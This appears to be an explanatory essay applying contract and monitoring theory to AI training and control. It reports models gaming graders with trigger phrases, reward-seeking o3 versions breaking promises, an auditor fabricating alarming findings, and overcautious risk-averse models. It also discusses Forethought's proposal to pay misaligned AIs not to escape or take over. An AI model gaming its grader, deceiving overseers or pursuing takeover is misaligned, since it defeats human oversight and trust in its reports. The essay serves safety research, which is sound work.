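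These differences also make pay-for-quality contracts more expensive. Suppose the good model passes the coarse test 80% of the time under one provider's settings and 70% under another's, while the cheap model always passes 40% of the time. A customer that can't tell the settings apart must offer a bonus of 3.33 instead of 2.50 to ensure that either provider uses the good model. The provider with the 80% pass rate then costs 2.67 on average instead of 2.00. A test that passed both providers' good models 80% of the time would remove the extra cost, even if it still passed the cheap model 40% of the time.

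## Does the result hold for a reward signal that trains a model?

A developer that trains a model pays it nothing. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for a prompt, a grader scores each one, and software adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The essay *models don't get reward* argues that this resembles selection more than payment, because the model never receives anything. It adds that the comparison with selection can also mislead, since gradient descent favours some high-scoring models over others.

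The developer gives up nothing by handing out reward, reward can be negative, and the model has no outside option because it can't refuse training. Standard training also maximises average reward, so the nearest textbook case is a risk-neutral agent that the principal can fine without limit. In that case, a better monitor doesn't lower expected pay.

A model in training usually bears no effort cost either, so careful work is its best policy under any grader that gives careful work a higher average reward than careless work, as the coarse test does. The developer does pay for the computing power to generate outputs and update the model, and for the labels or checks behind each grade. A better grader can reduce those costs.

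### Fewer samples from a richer signal

Most of these training methods estimate a policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise its average reward. For one sampled output y, the estimate is

(R − b) ψ(y),

where R is the reward, b is a baseline that reduces noise, and ψ(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. Single estimates are noisy, so the developer averages many of them. The noisier they are, the more outputs it needs.

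Suppose the old grader's signal r is a garbling of a new grader's signal s, with blurring probabilities g(r|s), and the old reward is R′(r). The developer can switch to the new grader and give the average of the old reward for each new signal:

R(s) = Σᵣ g(r|s) R′(r).

As with payments, every output keeps the same average reward, so the gradient estimate has the same average too. Its second moment, the average of its squared length, changes by

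E[(R′ − b)² ‖ψ(y)‖²] − E[(R − b)² ‖ψ(y)‖²] = E[Var(R′|s) ‖ψ(y)‖²] ≥ 0.

The average is unchanged, so the variance falls or stays the same along with the second moment. The developer therefore needs no more outputs than before for an equally precise estimate. This step is the Rao–Blackwell theorem, named partly after the same David Blackwell. The same step replaced a risk-averse agent's lottery with a sure payment, but here squared noise takes the place of the risk premium.

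The argument still works if the baseline is the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt, because the estimate is then linear in the rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the estimate non-linear, so the guarantee is no longer exact. The result also covers only one update from a given model, so it doesn't prove that a long training run will end with a better model.

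### A checker with known error rates

A checker might pass 80% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones, the same rates as the coarse test. A developer who knows these rates can set the reward to 1.5 for a pass and −1 for a failure. Correct outputs then receive an average reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The same bonus and fine made a risk-neutral agent work carefully at the first-best cost.

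A perfect checker would give a reward of exactly 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. With the noisy checker, the reward has a variance of 1 for a correct output and 1.5 for an incorrect one. With the sharper test, the corrected rewards are 1.14 and −0.29, and the variances fall to 0.18 and 0.33.

To turn this into a number of samples, consider a model with a single parameter, which sets its chance of a correct output. For each grader, let the developer choose the least noisy reward that averages 1 more for correct outputs than for incorrect ones. The number of outputs it needs for an equally precise gradient, with the coarse test set to 100, is:

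| Grader | Model right 10% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse test | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sharper test | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| Graded failures | 49 | 77 | 91 |
| Graded passes | 86 | 64 | 34 |

Grading failures and grading passes both save samples. Grading failures helps most early in training, when correct outputs are rare. Each correct output then changes the model a lot, so noise in its reward does a lot of harm. A heavy penalty for severe failures adds little of this noise because correct outputs seldom get that grade. Late in training, incorrect outputs are rare and noise in their rewards matters more. A large reward for distinguished passes adds little of that noise.

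The sharper test may still cost more than it saves. If the model is right half the time, the test cuts the number of outputs needed by a factor of 4.9, so it saves money only if generating and grading each output costs less than 4.9 times as much as before.

### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

A result from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, seems to contradict this. They prove that a more accurate reward model can train a model more slowly. Their reward models are graders that learn from people's preferences to score outputs, and they define accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model puts in the right order.

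The speed of training depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for outputs the model is likely to produce. The time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

The paper constructs two extreme reward models for training a simplified model in which every output has its own parameter. The first ranks every pair of outputs correctly but gives almost the same score to all the likely ones, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks nearly every pair wrongly but scores one good output far above the rest, so training is fast. The paper also shows that the best reward model for one starting model can work poorly for another, because the two starting models produce different outputs.

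In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own outputs and outputs from other sources. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs |
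|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on outputs from elsewhere | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of them raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of reward variance and overall accuracy. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because the gains from an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and may reverse once the model being trained exploits the reward model's errors.

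The word "variance" covers two different things here. The total variance of the reward is

Var(R) = Var(E[R|y]) + E[Var(R|y)].

The first term measures differences between outputs, and without them the expected gradient is zero. The second measures noise in the grade of a single output. A reward model that always gives the same output the same score has no such noise, so Razin and colleagues are measuring the first term. Replacing the old reward with its average given a richer signal doesn't change the first term but shrinks the second. If the model is right half the time, the corrected coarse-test reward has a variance of 0.25 between outputs and 1.25 within them. With a perfect checker, the variance between outputs is still 0.25, but the variance within them is zero.

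A reward's accuracy also differs from its rank in Blackwell's order. The squeezed reward and the true reward are equally informative in Blackwell's sense, because a developer that knew how the scores had been squeezed could recover the true ones. The model learns slowly from the squeezed reward because that reward is a poor payment rule, much as a principal can lose money by installing a better test and keeping the old bonus.

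The same difference appears when the people who label outputs disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds that a reward model trained on the split of votes gives smaller gaps between outputs than one trained only on which output won. The vote split contains more information than the winner alone, yet it can produce a flatter reward. Training on winners alone also tended to make the model's confidence less reliable.

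### Partial credit

Developers with a finer signal are also tempted to give partial credit, which changes the average reward of each output. The averaging argument then no longer applies, and training can get worse.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) follows up the earlier work by asking which reward errors do harm. Some are harmless, such as a wrong score for an output the model almost never produces, and others help. In one of the paper's simulations, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the mediocre output is much more likely at the start, training first concentrates on it and then stalls, because a model that nearly always gives the same output gets almost no gradient. Wrongly scoring the mediocre output at −1 lets the model learn the best output without this delay, which can be arbitrarily long.

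The experiments tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. One constraint, for example, was to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked.

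Partial credit for overlap with the right answer did better than a reward for exact answers in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). In two of three runs, overlap combined with a reward for correct formatting did best. In the third, the model trained on overlap alone answered 35% of new questions exactly, against 9% for the untrained model. But in one of the other two runs, training on overlap alone led to a deep collapse lasting about 60 steps.

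Even so, the finer signal isn't harmful in itself, because a developer that sees the partial scores can still reward only full correctness. But the developer has to know which reward suits its model, and it doesn't yet have a dependable way to find out. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that ignore harmless errors, and even these correlated below 0.4 with the gain from training.

### Grading each step

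A record of which steps in a solution were right, together with the final answer, is more informative than the final answer alone. Suppose a solution needs two steps, and the model gets each right 80% of the time. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct first step earns 1 or 0 depending on the second step, which gives no information about the first. A developer that grades steps can instead give a correct first step 0.8 and an incorrect one 0. This keeps the average reward the same and removes the noise from the second step.

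The figure of 0.8 depends on how good the model currently is at the second step, so the right credit changes during training. The step grades also have to be correct. They often come from a process reward model, which scores reasoning steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes several failures. One such grader became less accurate as training went on when the developers didn't update it. When researchers trained a model against another grader and then rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward vanished, so the grader had partly been rewarding style. In a third case, a small model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%.

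Those failures don't contradict the theorem, which applies when a developer keeps a final-answer check and adds reliable step grades. A learned grader that replaces the check is a different monitor with its own errors.

### Random errors

Many developers now use programs as graders, for example to compare a final answer with a key or run tests on code. These programs make mistakes too. If a checker accepts incorrect outputs at rate ρ⁺, rejects correct ones at rate ρ⁻, and errs at random otherwise, the average reward is

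ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*,

where r* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is the difference between the two pass rates, which also sets the size of the bonus in a pass-fail contract. It is 0.4 for the coarse test and 0.7 for the sharper one.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that noisy rewards mostly just slow training when J is positive. When J is zero or negative, training stagnates or makes the model worse, and more computing power doesn't help. In results that Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B went from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicted slower learning at most.

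Noise can also lower the final score if the developer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. With the usual penalty, training multiplies the odds of a correct output by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty and the gap is the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect outputs. If λ is 0.2 and the starting model is right half the time, the trained model is right 99% of the time with a perfect checker that gives 1 or 0, and 88% with the coarse test. The developer can reach 99% with the coarse test by multiplying its reward by 2.5, but this also multiplies the noise.

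J alone doesn't determine how well the trained model scores. In a coding experiment in the survey, two runs both had a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Blackwell's order can't explain the difference, because it generally doesn't rank two such checkers.

### Errors the model can exploit

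A table with one row for correct outputs and one for incorrect outputs can leave out the most important option, as with the earlier agent that could fake its results.

Suppose a developer replaces the coarse test with an AI judge that passes 95% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones. For these two kinds of output, the judge is more informative, because the developer can copy the coarse test by recording a pass, at random, for 82% of the outputs the judge passes and 35% of those it fails. But suppose the judge also passes every answer that opens with a certain phrase, right or wrong, and the phrase doesn't affect the coarse test.

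| Output | Coarse test passes | Judge passes | Copied reward from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, without the phrase | 80% | 95% | 0.80 |
| Incorrect, without the phrase | 40% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Correct, with the phrase | 80% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Incorrect, with the phrase | 40% | 100% | 0.82 |

Once the model can use the phrase, no blurring rule turns the judge into the coarse test. Under the copied reward, a wrong answer with the phrase earns as much as a right answer with it, and slightly more than a right answer without it. The model does best by always using the phrase and then has no reason to get the answer right, so the judge is worse for training than the coarse test even though it is better on average.

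Real graders have such weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that approved generic openings to an argument. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In a controlled arithmetic experiment, training against a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 86% to under 1%. A similar checker that accepted its trigger only half the time didn't cause such a drop, because the trigger didn't earn enough extra reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore treats accepting wrong outputs as a greater concern than rejecting right ones, since only the first error rewards a model for failing.

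The agent in the standard theory considers every option from the start, whereas training reinforces only what the model already produces at least occasionally. In the arithmetic experiment, the damage grew with both the extra reward for the trigger and how often the model used the trigger at the start. A grader that is safe for one model can therefore badly damage another that happens to find the grader's weakness.

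Some natural errors are mild. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies test suites that consistently pass wrong programs for particular tasks, and before training begins it measures where these errors lie. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which leaky tests inflated training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

Averaging over more graders helps less if they make the same mistakes. According to the survey, nine leading AI judges provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. A grader's error rates can also change once training starts. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that catches cheating early in training may miss it later, because penalties teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. They propose confining what the model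 learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters and deleting them after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed.

Changing the form of the evidence can help as well. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a grader scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or claim conclusions it hadn't established. Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The auditor also needed training on models without hidden bad behaviour, which kept its false alarms rare.

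### Pleasing the grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader wants and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. For example, a model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it could cheat on a test but holds back because a grader would probably notice.

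As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one produce the same outputs. Every signal is then equally likely from both models, so no reward can favour one over the other. When the grader makes a mistake, the reward favours the reward-seeking model. A more accurate grader removes that advantage but doesn't give the well-intentioned model one.

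Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by changing what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

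| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke it, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In a set of coding tests about style, the model also tended to side with the grader more often over the run. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. The replication was a course project on a different model, so it casts more doubt on how general the pattern is than on the o3 result.

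Why reward-seeking would grow is an open question. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that a trait that earns no reward can still spread if it tends to occur in outputs that do. Thinking about the grader could spread this way. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because guessing what a grader will reward is useful in every task, unlike a trick that works in only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test such explanations by measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common.

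### Do trained models respond to announced incentives?

Training changes a model whether or not the model has information about the reward. A principal that announces a payment rule to a model that has already been trained relies on the model to read the announcement and act on it.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two models in 240 runs on 60 tasks of the kind people give a personal assistant. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded (p = 0.62), but giving them more resources did. On the hardest group of tasks, success rose from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. At that cost, the extra resources would produce more successes per dollar only if the models' initial success rate were below about 21%.

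The second result is about ability, since more computing power can improve a model's performance without motivating it. Su also reports that incentives based on past performance reduced cheating, but this was in a simulation that assumes the agent responds to them. The experiment with real models therefore provides no evidence that a promised bonus makes a model try harder, although a small effect could easily go undetected in 240 runs.

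The o3 results show a much stronger response, but the two experiments measured different things. Su counted successes on tasks where a model may already have been doing its best, while Højmark and colleagues had o3 choose between two things it was able to do. They also instilled the belief through training instead of stating it in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve a stated preference or treat it as a test. A model's beliefs about its grader can therefore change its behaviour a great deal, even if mentioning a bonus in the prompt doesn't.

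## Is a risk-averse AI cheaper to pay for cooperation, and does monitoring still help?

Risk aversion has two opposing effects on the cost of incentivising an agent. It makes uncertain pay less attractive, which raises the cost, so in the standard model a risk-averse agent can cost more than a risk-neutral one. It also makes a gamble on disobedience less attractive, which lowers the cost. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill rely on this second effect in a Forethought proposal, which argues that developers should make AIs risk-averse so that cooperation becomes cheap to buy.

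### The proposal

Suppose training leaves a model misaligned, with a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If it pursues this goal openly, the developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to escape their control. Payment would give it something to lose, because the developers would let it spend its pay largely as it liked and would stop paying if they caught it rebelling.

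Paying a risk-neutral model to cooperate would be far too expensive. If it had an even chance of taking over the universe, it would cooperate only in exchange for more than half the universe. A payment that large would also make the model dangerous, and the model would probably not believe the promise. Forethought therefore proposes training models to value each extra dollar less than the last. A misaligned model trained this way would still want to pursue its own goals, such as making paperclips, but it would prefer a modest, reliable income to a risky takeover attempt.

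The proposal is a backup in case developers fail to give their models good goals. If the developers succeed, paying the models costs little, because the models will spend the money on things people value.

Developers could use payment to learn about a model as well as to restrain it. If they let it spend a small sum freely, its purchases may reveal its goals. They could also pay it to look for security flaws or to stop sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Suppose solving a safety problem would cut the model's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral model would solve it only in return for almost 2% of the universe, while Forethought's example of a risk-averse model would do it for about $2.

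### Why a risky alternative is cheap to beat

That model has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so its attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer. Its utility from wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Utility never reaches 1, and every extra $69 halves the remaining distance.

Suppose disobedience succeeds with probability p and brings a prize of W dollars, while failure leaves the model with nothing. A sure payment of x is enough if

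1 − e^(−0.01x) ≥ p(1 − e^(−0.01W)).

When the prize is very large, the last bracket is almost exactly 1, and the smallest sufficient payment is

x = −ln(1 − p)/0.01.

| Chance that disobedience succeeds | Risk-averse model, very large prize | Risk-neutral model, prize of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $69 | $500,000 |
| 90% | $230 | $900,000 |
| 99% | $461 | $990,000 |

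The risk-averse model is cheap to pay for cooperation because its utility has an upper limit, so a prize of $1 trillion is worth hardly more to it than one of $1,000. Ordinary risk aversion would not be enough to keep the payment small. A model with the square-root utility used earlier would have to be paid $250,000 to give up an even chance of $1 million, and $250 million to give up an even chance of $1 billion.

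Uncertain pay still carries a risk premium. The next table shows what the developer would spend on average to stop a model from stealing $50 for certain, or from taking an even chance at stealing $1 million. A cooperating model receives its pay either always or 90% of the time, and a disobedient model is never paid.

| Alternative to cooperating | Pay for cooperating | Risk-neutral model | Risk-averse model |
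|---|---|---|---|
| $50 for certain | Certain | $50 | $50 |
| $50 for certain | 90% likely | $50 | $52 |
| Even chance of $1 million | Certain | $500,000 | $69 |
| Even chance of $1 million | 90% likely | $500,000 | $73 |

A risk-averse AI is cheaper to pay for cooperation when its alternative is a gamble for a huge prize, because it values the gamble less, and this saves far more than the risk premium adds to its pay. If the alternative is certain, there is no such saving, so risk aversion can only add to the cost.

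### When payment is uncertain

The $73 comes from a monitor that sometimes fails a cooperating model. If the model receives its pay with probability q, the payment has to satisfy q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) ≥ p, which gives

x = −ln(1 − p/q)/0.01.

With an even chance of successful disobedience, the amounts are:

| Chance that a cooperating model receives its pay | Payment needed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
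| 100% | $69 | $69 |
| 90% | $81 | $73 |
| 70% | $125 | $88 |
| 60% | $179 | $108 |
| 51% | $393 | $201 |
| 50% or less | No payment is enough | – |

Forethought uses the 51% case as its main example. The $393 is the present value of all future pay, equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the model discounts the future at 10% a year. For a model that writes 100 tokens a second, that is roughly 0.1% of what leading developers charge customers.

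The last row follows from the limit on utility. However much the developer offers, the payment is worth less than 1 to the model, so a chance q of receiving it is worth less than q. A chance p of an enormous prize is worth almost exactly p, so the developer can't outbid the prize if q is no higher than p. A risk-neutral model has no such limit. If it expected to be paid only 40% of the time, the developer could outweigh an even chance of $1 million by offering more than $1.25 million. The bounded utility that makes the risk-averse model cheap to pay also means that no payment can win it over if it thinks it is more likely to get the prize than to be paid.

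The relevant probability is the model's own estimate that it will be paid, which includes any doubt that the developer will keep its promise. If a monitor correctly passes 90% of cooperating models, but the model sees only a 55% chance that the developer will honour a pass, its estimated chance of payment is 49.5%. No payment, however large, can then induce it to cooperate if not cooperating has a 50% chance of success.

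### What a better monitor adds

A model can also get paid when it doesn't deserve it. Suppose a model that disobeys and fails still gets paid if the monitor misses what it did. The four example monitors can represent this case if we replace careful work with cooperation and careless work with disobedience.

Under the coarse test, a cooperating model passes 80% of the time. A disobedient model with an even chance of success wins the prize half the time and otherwise passes 40% of the time, so it has a 20% chance of being paid anyway. If a payment is worth U to the model, cooperation gives it 0.8U and disobedience gives it 0.5 + 0.2U. For cooperation to be worth at least as much, U must be at least 0.83, which takes a payment of $179 and costs $143 on average.

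Using the cheapest contract for each monitor, with no negative payments, the expected costs are:

| Monitor | 10% chance of success | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitor | $10.5 | $69.3 | $120.4 |
| Coarse test | $20.6 | $143.3 | Impossible |
| Sharper test | $13.5 | $88.3 | $161.3 |
| Graded failures | $20.6 | $135.9 | $227.1 |
| Graded passes | $13.2 | $140.8 | Impossible |

No improved monitor makes cooperation more expensive than it is under the coarse test, as the theorem implies. But the most useful kind of evidence changes as the model becomes more capable. When disobedience rarely succeeds, grading passes is the best of the imperfect options and grading failures saves nothing. When disobedience succeeds 70% of the time, grading passes doesn't help, but grading failures makes a deal possible.

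To deter a very capable model, the developer has to pay generously after every result except the most incriminating one, and pay nothing after that one. This works only if a disobedient model is more likely to lose its pay than a cooperating one. A disobedient model loses its pay only if its attempt fails and the monitor then returns the incriminating result, so the likelihood ratio of that result must be below 1 − p. A severe failure has a ratio of 1/8, so it can support a deal with a model whose chance of success is below 87.5%. The coarse test's failure has a ratio of 1/3, so its limit is 66.7%. Better evidence of good behaviour can't raise either limit.

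Monitoring can also stop disobedience before it succeeds. If it reduces the chance of success from 50% to 10%, the sure payment falls from $69 to $11. With a risk-neutral model and a $1 million prize, the same change would save $400,000. A better monitor therefore saves little money when the model is risk-averse. It matters more because it can make a deal possible, which extra pay can't do when the probabilities are wrong.

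### Work that nobody can judge yet

Some of the work developers most want from AIs, such as research on aligning more powerful AIs, is hard to evaluate. If the monitor can't distinguish good research from bad, no payment can discourage bad research that would help the model take over.

Forethought suggests auditing parts of the work in depth, asking a different model to argue against it, or keeping the AI unsure how well people can judge it. Developers could also promise to pay once they can evaluate the work. In the 51% example, waiting five years raises the payment from $393 to $633 if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year.

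A promise to pay for research that people like could encourage the model to tell them what they want to hear. The developer could reduce this problem by making two separate payments. To discourage rebellion, it could pay a regular wage as long as it doesn't catch the model doing anything suspicious, even if it doesn't adopt the model's advice. To encourage good research, it could add a bonus later if the advice proves good. But the bonus works only if people can eventually recognise good research and the model expects them to keep their word.

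### Other objections

The proposal can't restrain a model that is almost certain to succeed at taking over. Forethought accepts this and hopes that earlier, weaker models will help developers align the stronger ones. But cautious models might take the money and wait for better odds. A reckless model that tried to take over and failed might give the public more convincing evidence of danger than one that quietly accepted a deal. But getting that evidence would require giving reckless models some real chance of success.

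Outsiders could also offer the model money. The limit on the model's utility protects the developer as long as the model trusts the developer more. For example, the model would choose a 51% chance of $394 from its developer over a 50% chance of the whole universe from an outsider. Forethought expects developers to be more credible because they can build a record of paying and because any outside offer might be a test. If an outsider became more credible, the developer couldn't regain the model's cooperation by offering more.

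Too much risk aversion can tempt an AI to steal a small amount that it is almost sure to get. Forethought's example model prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but a much more risk-averse model would steal the $10. There is more room for error on the side of too little risk aversion. If the risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 were 10,000 times smaller, the payment in the 51% example would rise to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be worth paying for a day's work by a very capable AI.

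A model with this utility function also puts enormous weight on avoiding extreme losses. It might refuse an instruction that slightly raised the risk of something it considered a catastrophe, or even try to take over to prevent one. Forethought replies that pay would let the model make a catastrophe less bad, which the model values almost as much as preventing one. If it were 90% sure of receiving and spending its pay during a catastrophe, it would accept instructions that made the catastrophe up to about ten times as likely, but it might still refuse one that raised a tiny risk a thousandfold. Forethought therefore advises against giving a model with this kind of risk aversion the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

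Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe is consistent, though it may seem strange and a clever model might reason its way out of it. Facing the same choice many times doesn't undermine the preference, because a CARA agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects all of them together.

Effort is harder to dismiss. If working lowers the model's utility by a fixed amount, extra pay will motivate it less as it gets richer, because each dollar adds less utility. Forethought hopes to train models whose choices don't depend on effort, which would remove the problem but add another requirement to training.

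### Can developers train this trait?

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that ordinary training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The deals described above need a much stronger effect, one that holds for prizes far larger than developers could offer in training.

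Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned at small stakes carries over to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose between gambles with prizes of up to $100, using the same coefficient of 0.01. They then offered it choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. One option, which they labelled "Cooperate", gave a better chance of a smaller prize, while the alternative resembled a risky rebellion.

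| Training method | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | About 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options were exactly tied | About 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Steering the model's internal activity | 39% |

The effects also appeared in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in a Gemma and a Llama model. The conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that training didn't significantly reduce scores on a general knowledge test, and that the learned risk aversion partly carried over to gambles with computing time, human lives and a user's money.

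These are large changes, but a 70% cooperation rate isn't safe. A model that cooperated with 70% probability on each choice, independently, would have less than a 3% chance of getting through ten such choices without rebelling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trait isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing the trait instead of demonstrating it. They wrote a short "constitution" with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and put it in the instructions of one copy of a model. They then trained a second copy, which never saw the constitution, to respond as the first would. The training used 960 open-ended situations and none of the multiple-choice gambles used in the test.

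Dhoot and colleagues tested character training on two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the standard gambles, it was competitive with the earlier methods, which had trained on that format. They then hid the choice inside a larger task, asked the model to act through a software tool, replaced the probabilities with words, or let it divide a budget freely. In these variations, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the earlier methods. On the Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favours character training, because the researchers picked the best of 12 constitutions for each model but ran each earlier method only once.

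In the constitution, statements about what the model is like worked better than rules about what to do, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The Gemma models took on the character much more fully than the Qwen models did, but only after a few million tokens of training.

In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to human lives and a user's money. Weak transfer to a user's money may be desirable, because under the constitution the model was supposed to be cautious with its own resources but follow users' preferences about theirs. In the test, caution was scored as correct in both cases.

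Two side effects could make deals harder. The best character-trained version of the largest Gemma model turned down every favourable gamble in a test for excessive caution, and an overly cautious model may prefer a small, safe theft to its wages. All four models also became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, which would make deferred payment more expensive. If a model discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, the five-year payment in the earlier example would rise from $633 to about $2,990. Scores on general knowledge barely changed, and changes in power-seeking were modest.

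Forethought also suggests paying models during ordinary reinforcement learning, with payments that rise faster than the reward. Suppose a full score earns $230 and a half score earns $60. Training treats a certain half score and an even chance of a full score as equally good, so the model would learn to value a sure $60 and an even chance of $230 equally. The developer wouldn't need to know what odds the model had in mind. But models learn nothing about risk from this method when the only possible scores are pass and fail, because every model then tries to pass.

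In both sets of experiments, the models chose between described gambles. None had a real opportunity to take over, and a model that understood its situation might pretend to be cautious until it had one. Forethought argues that risk aversion is simple enough for a model to learn before it is capable of such deception. As evidence that models can learn it quickly, Forethought cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. This supports the claim about speed, but GPT-4o had no reason to lie about those gambles.
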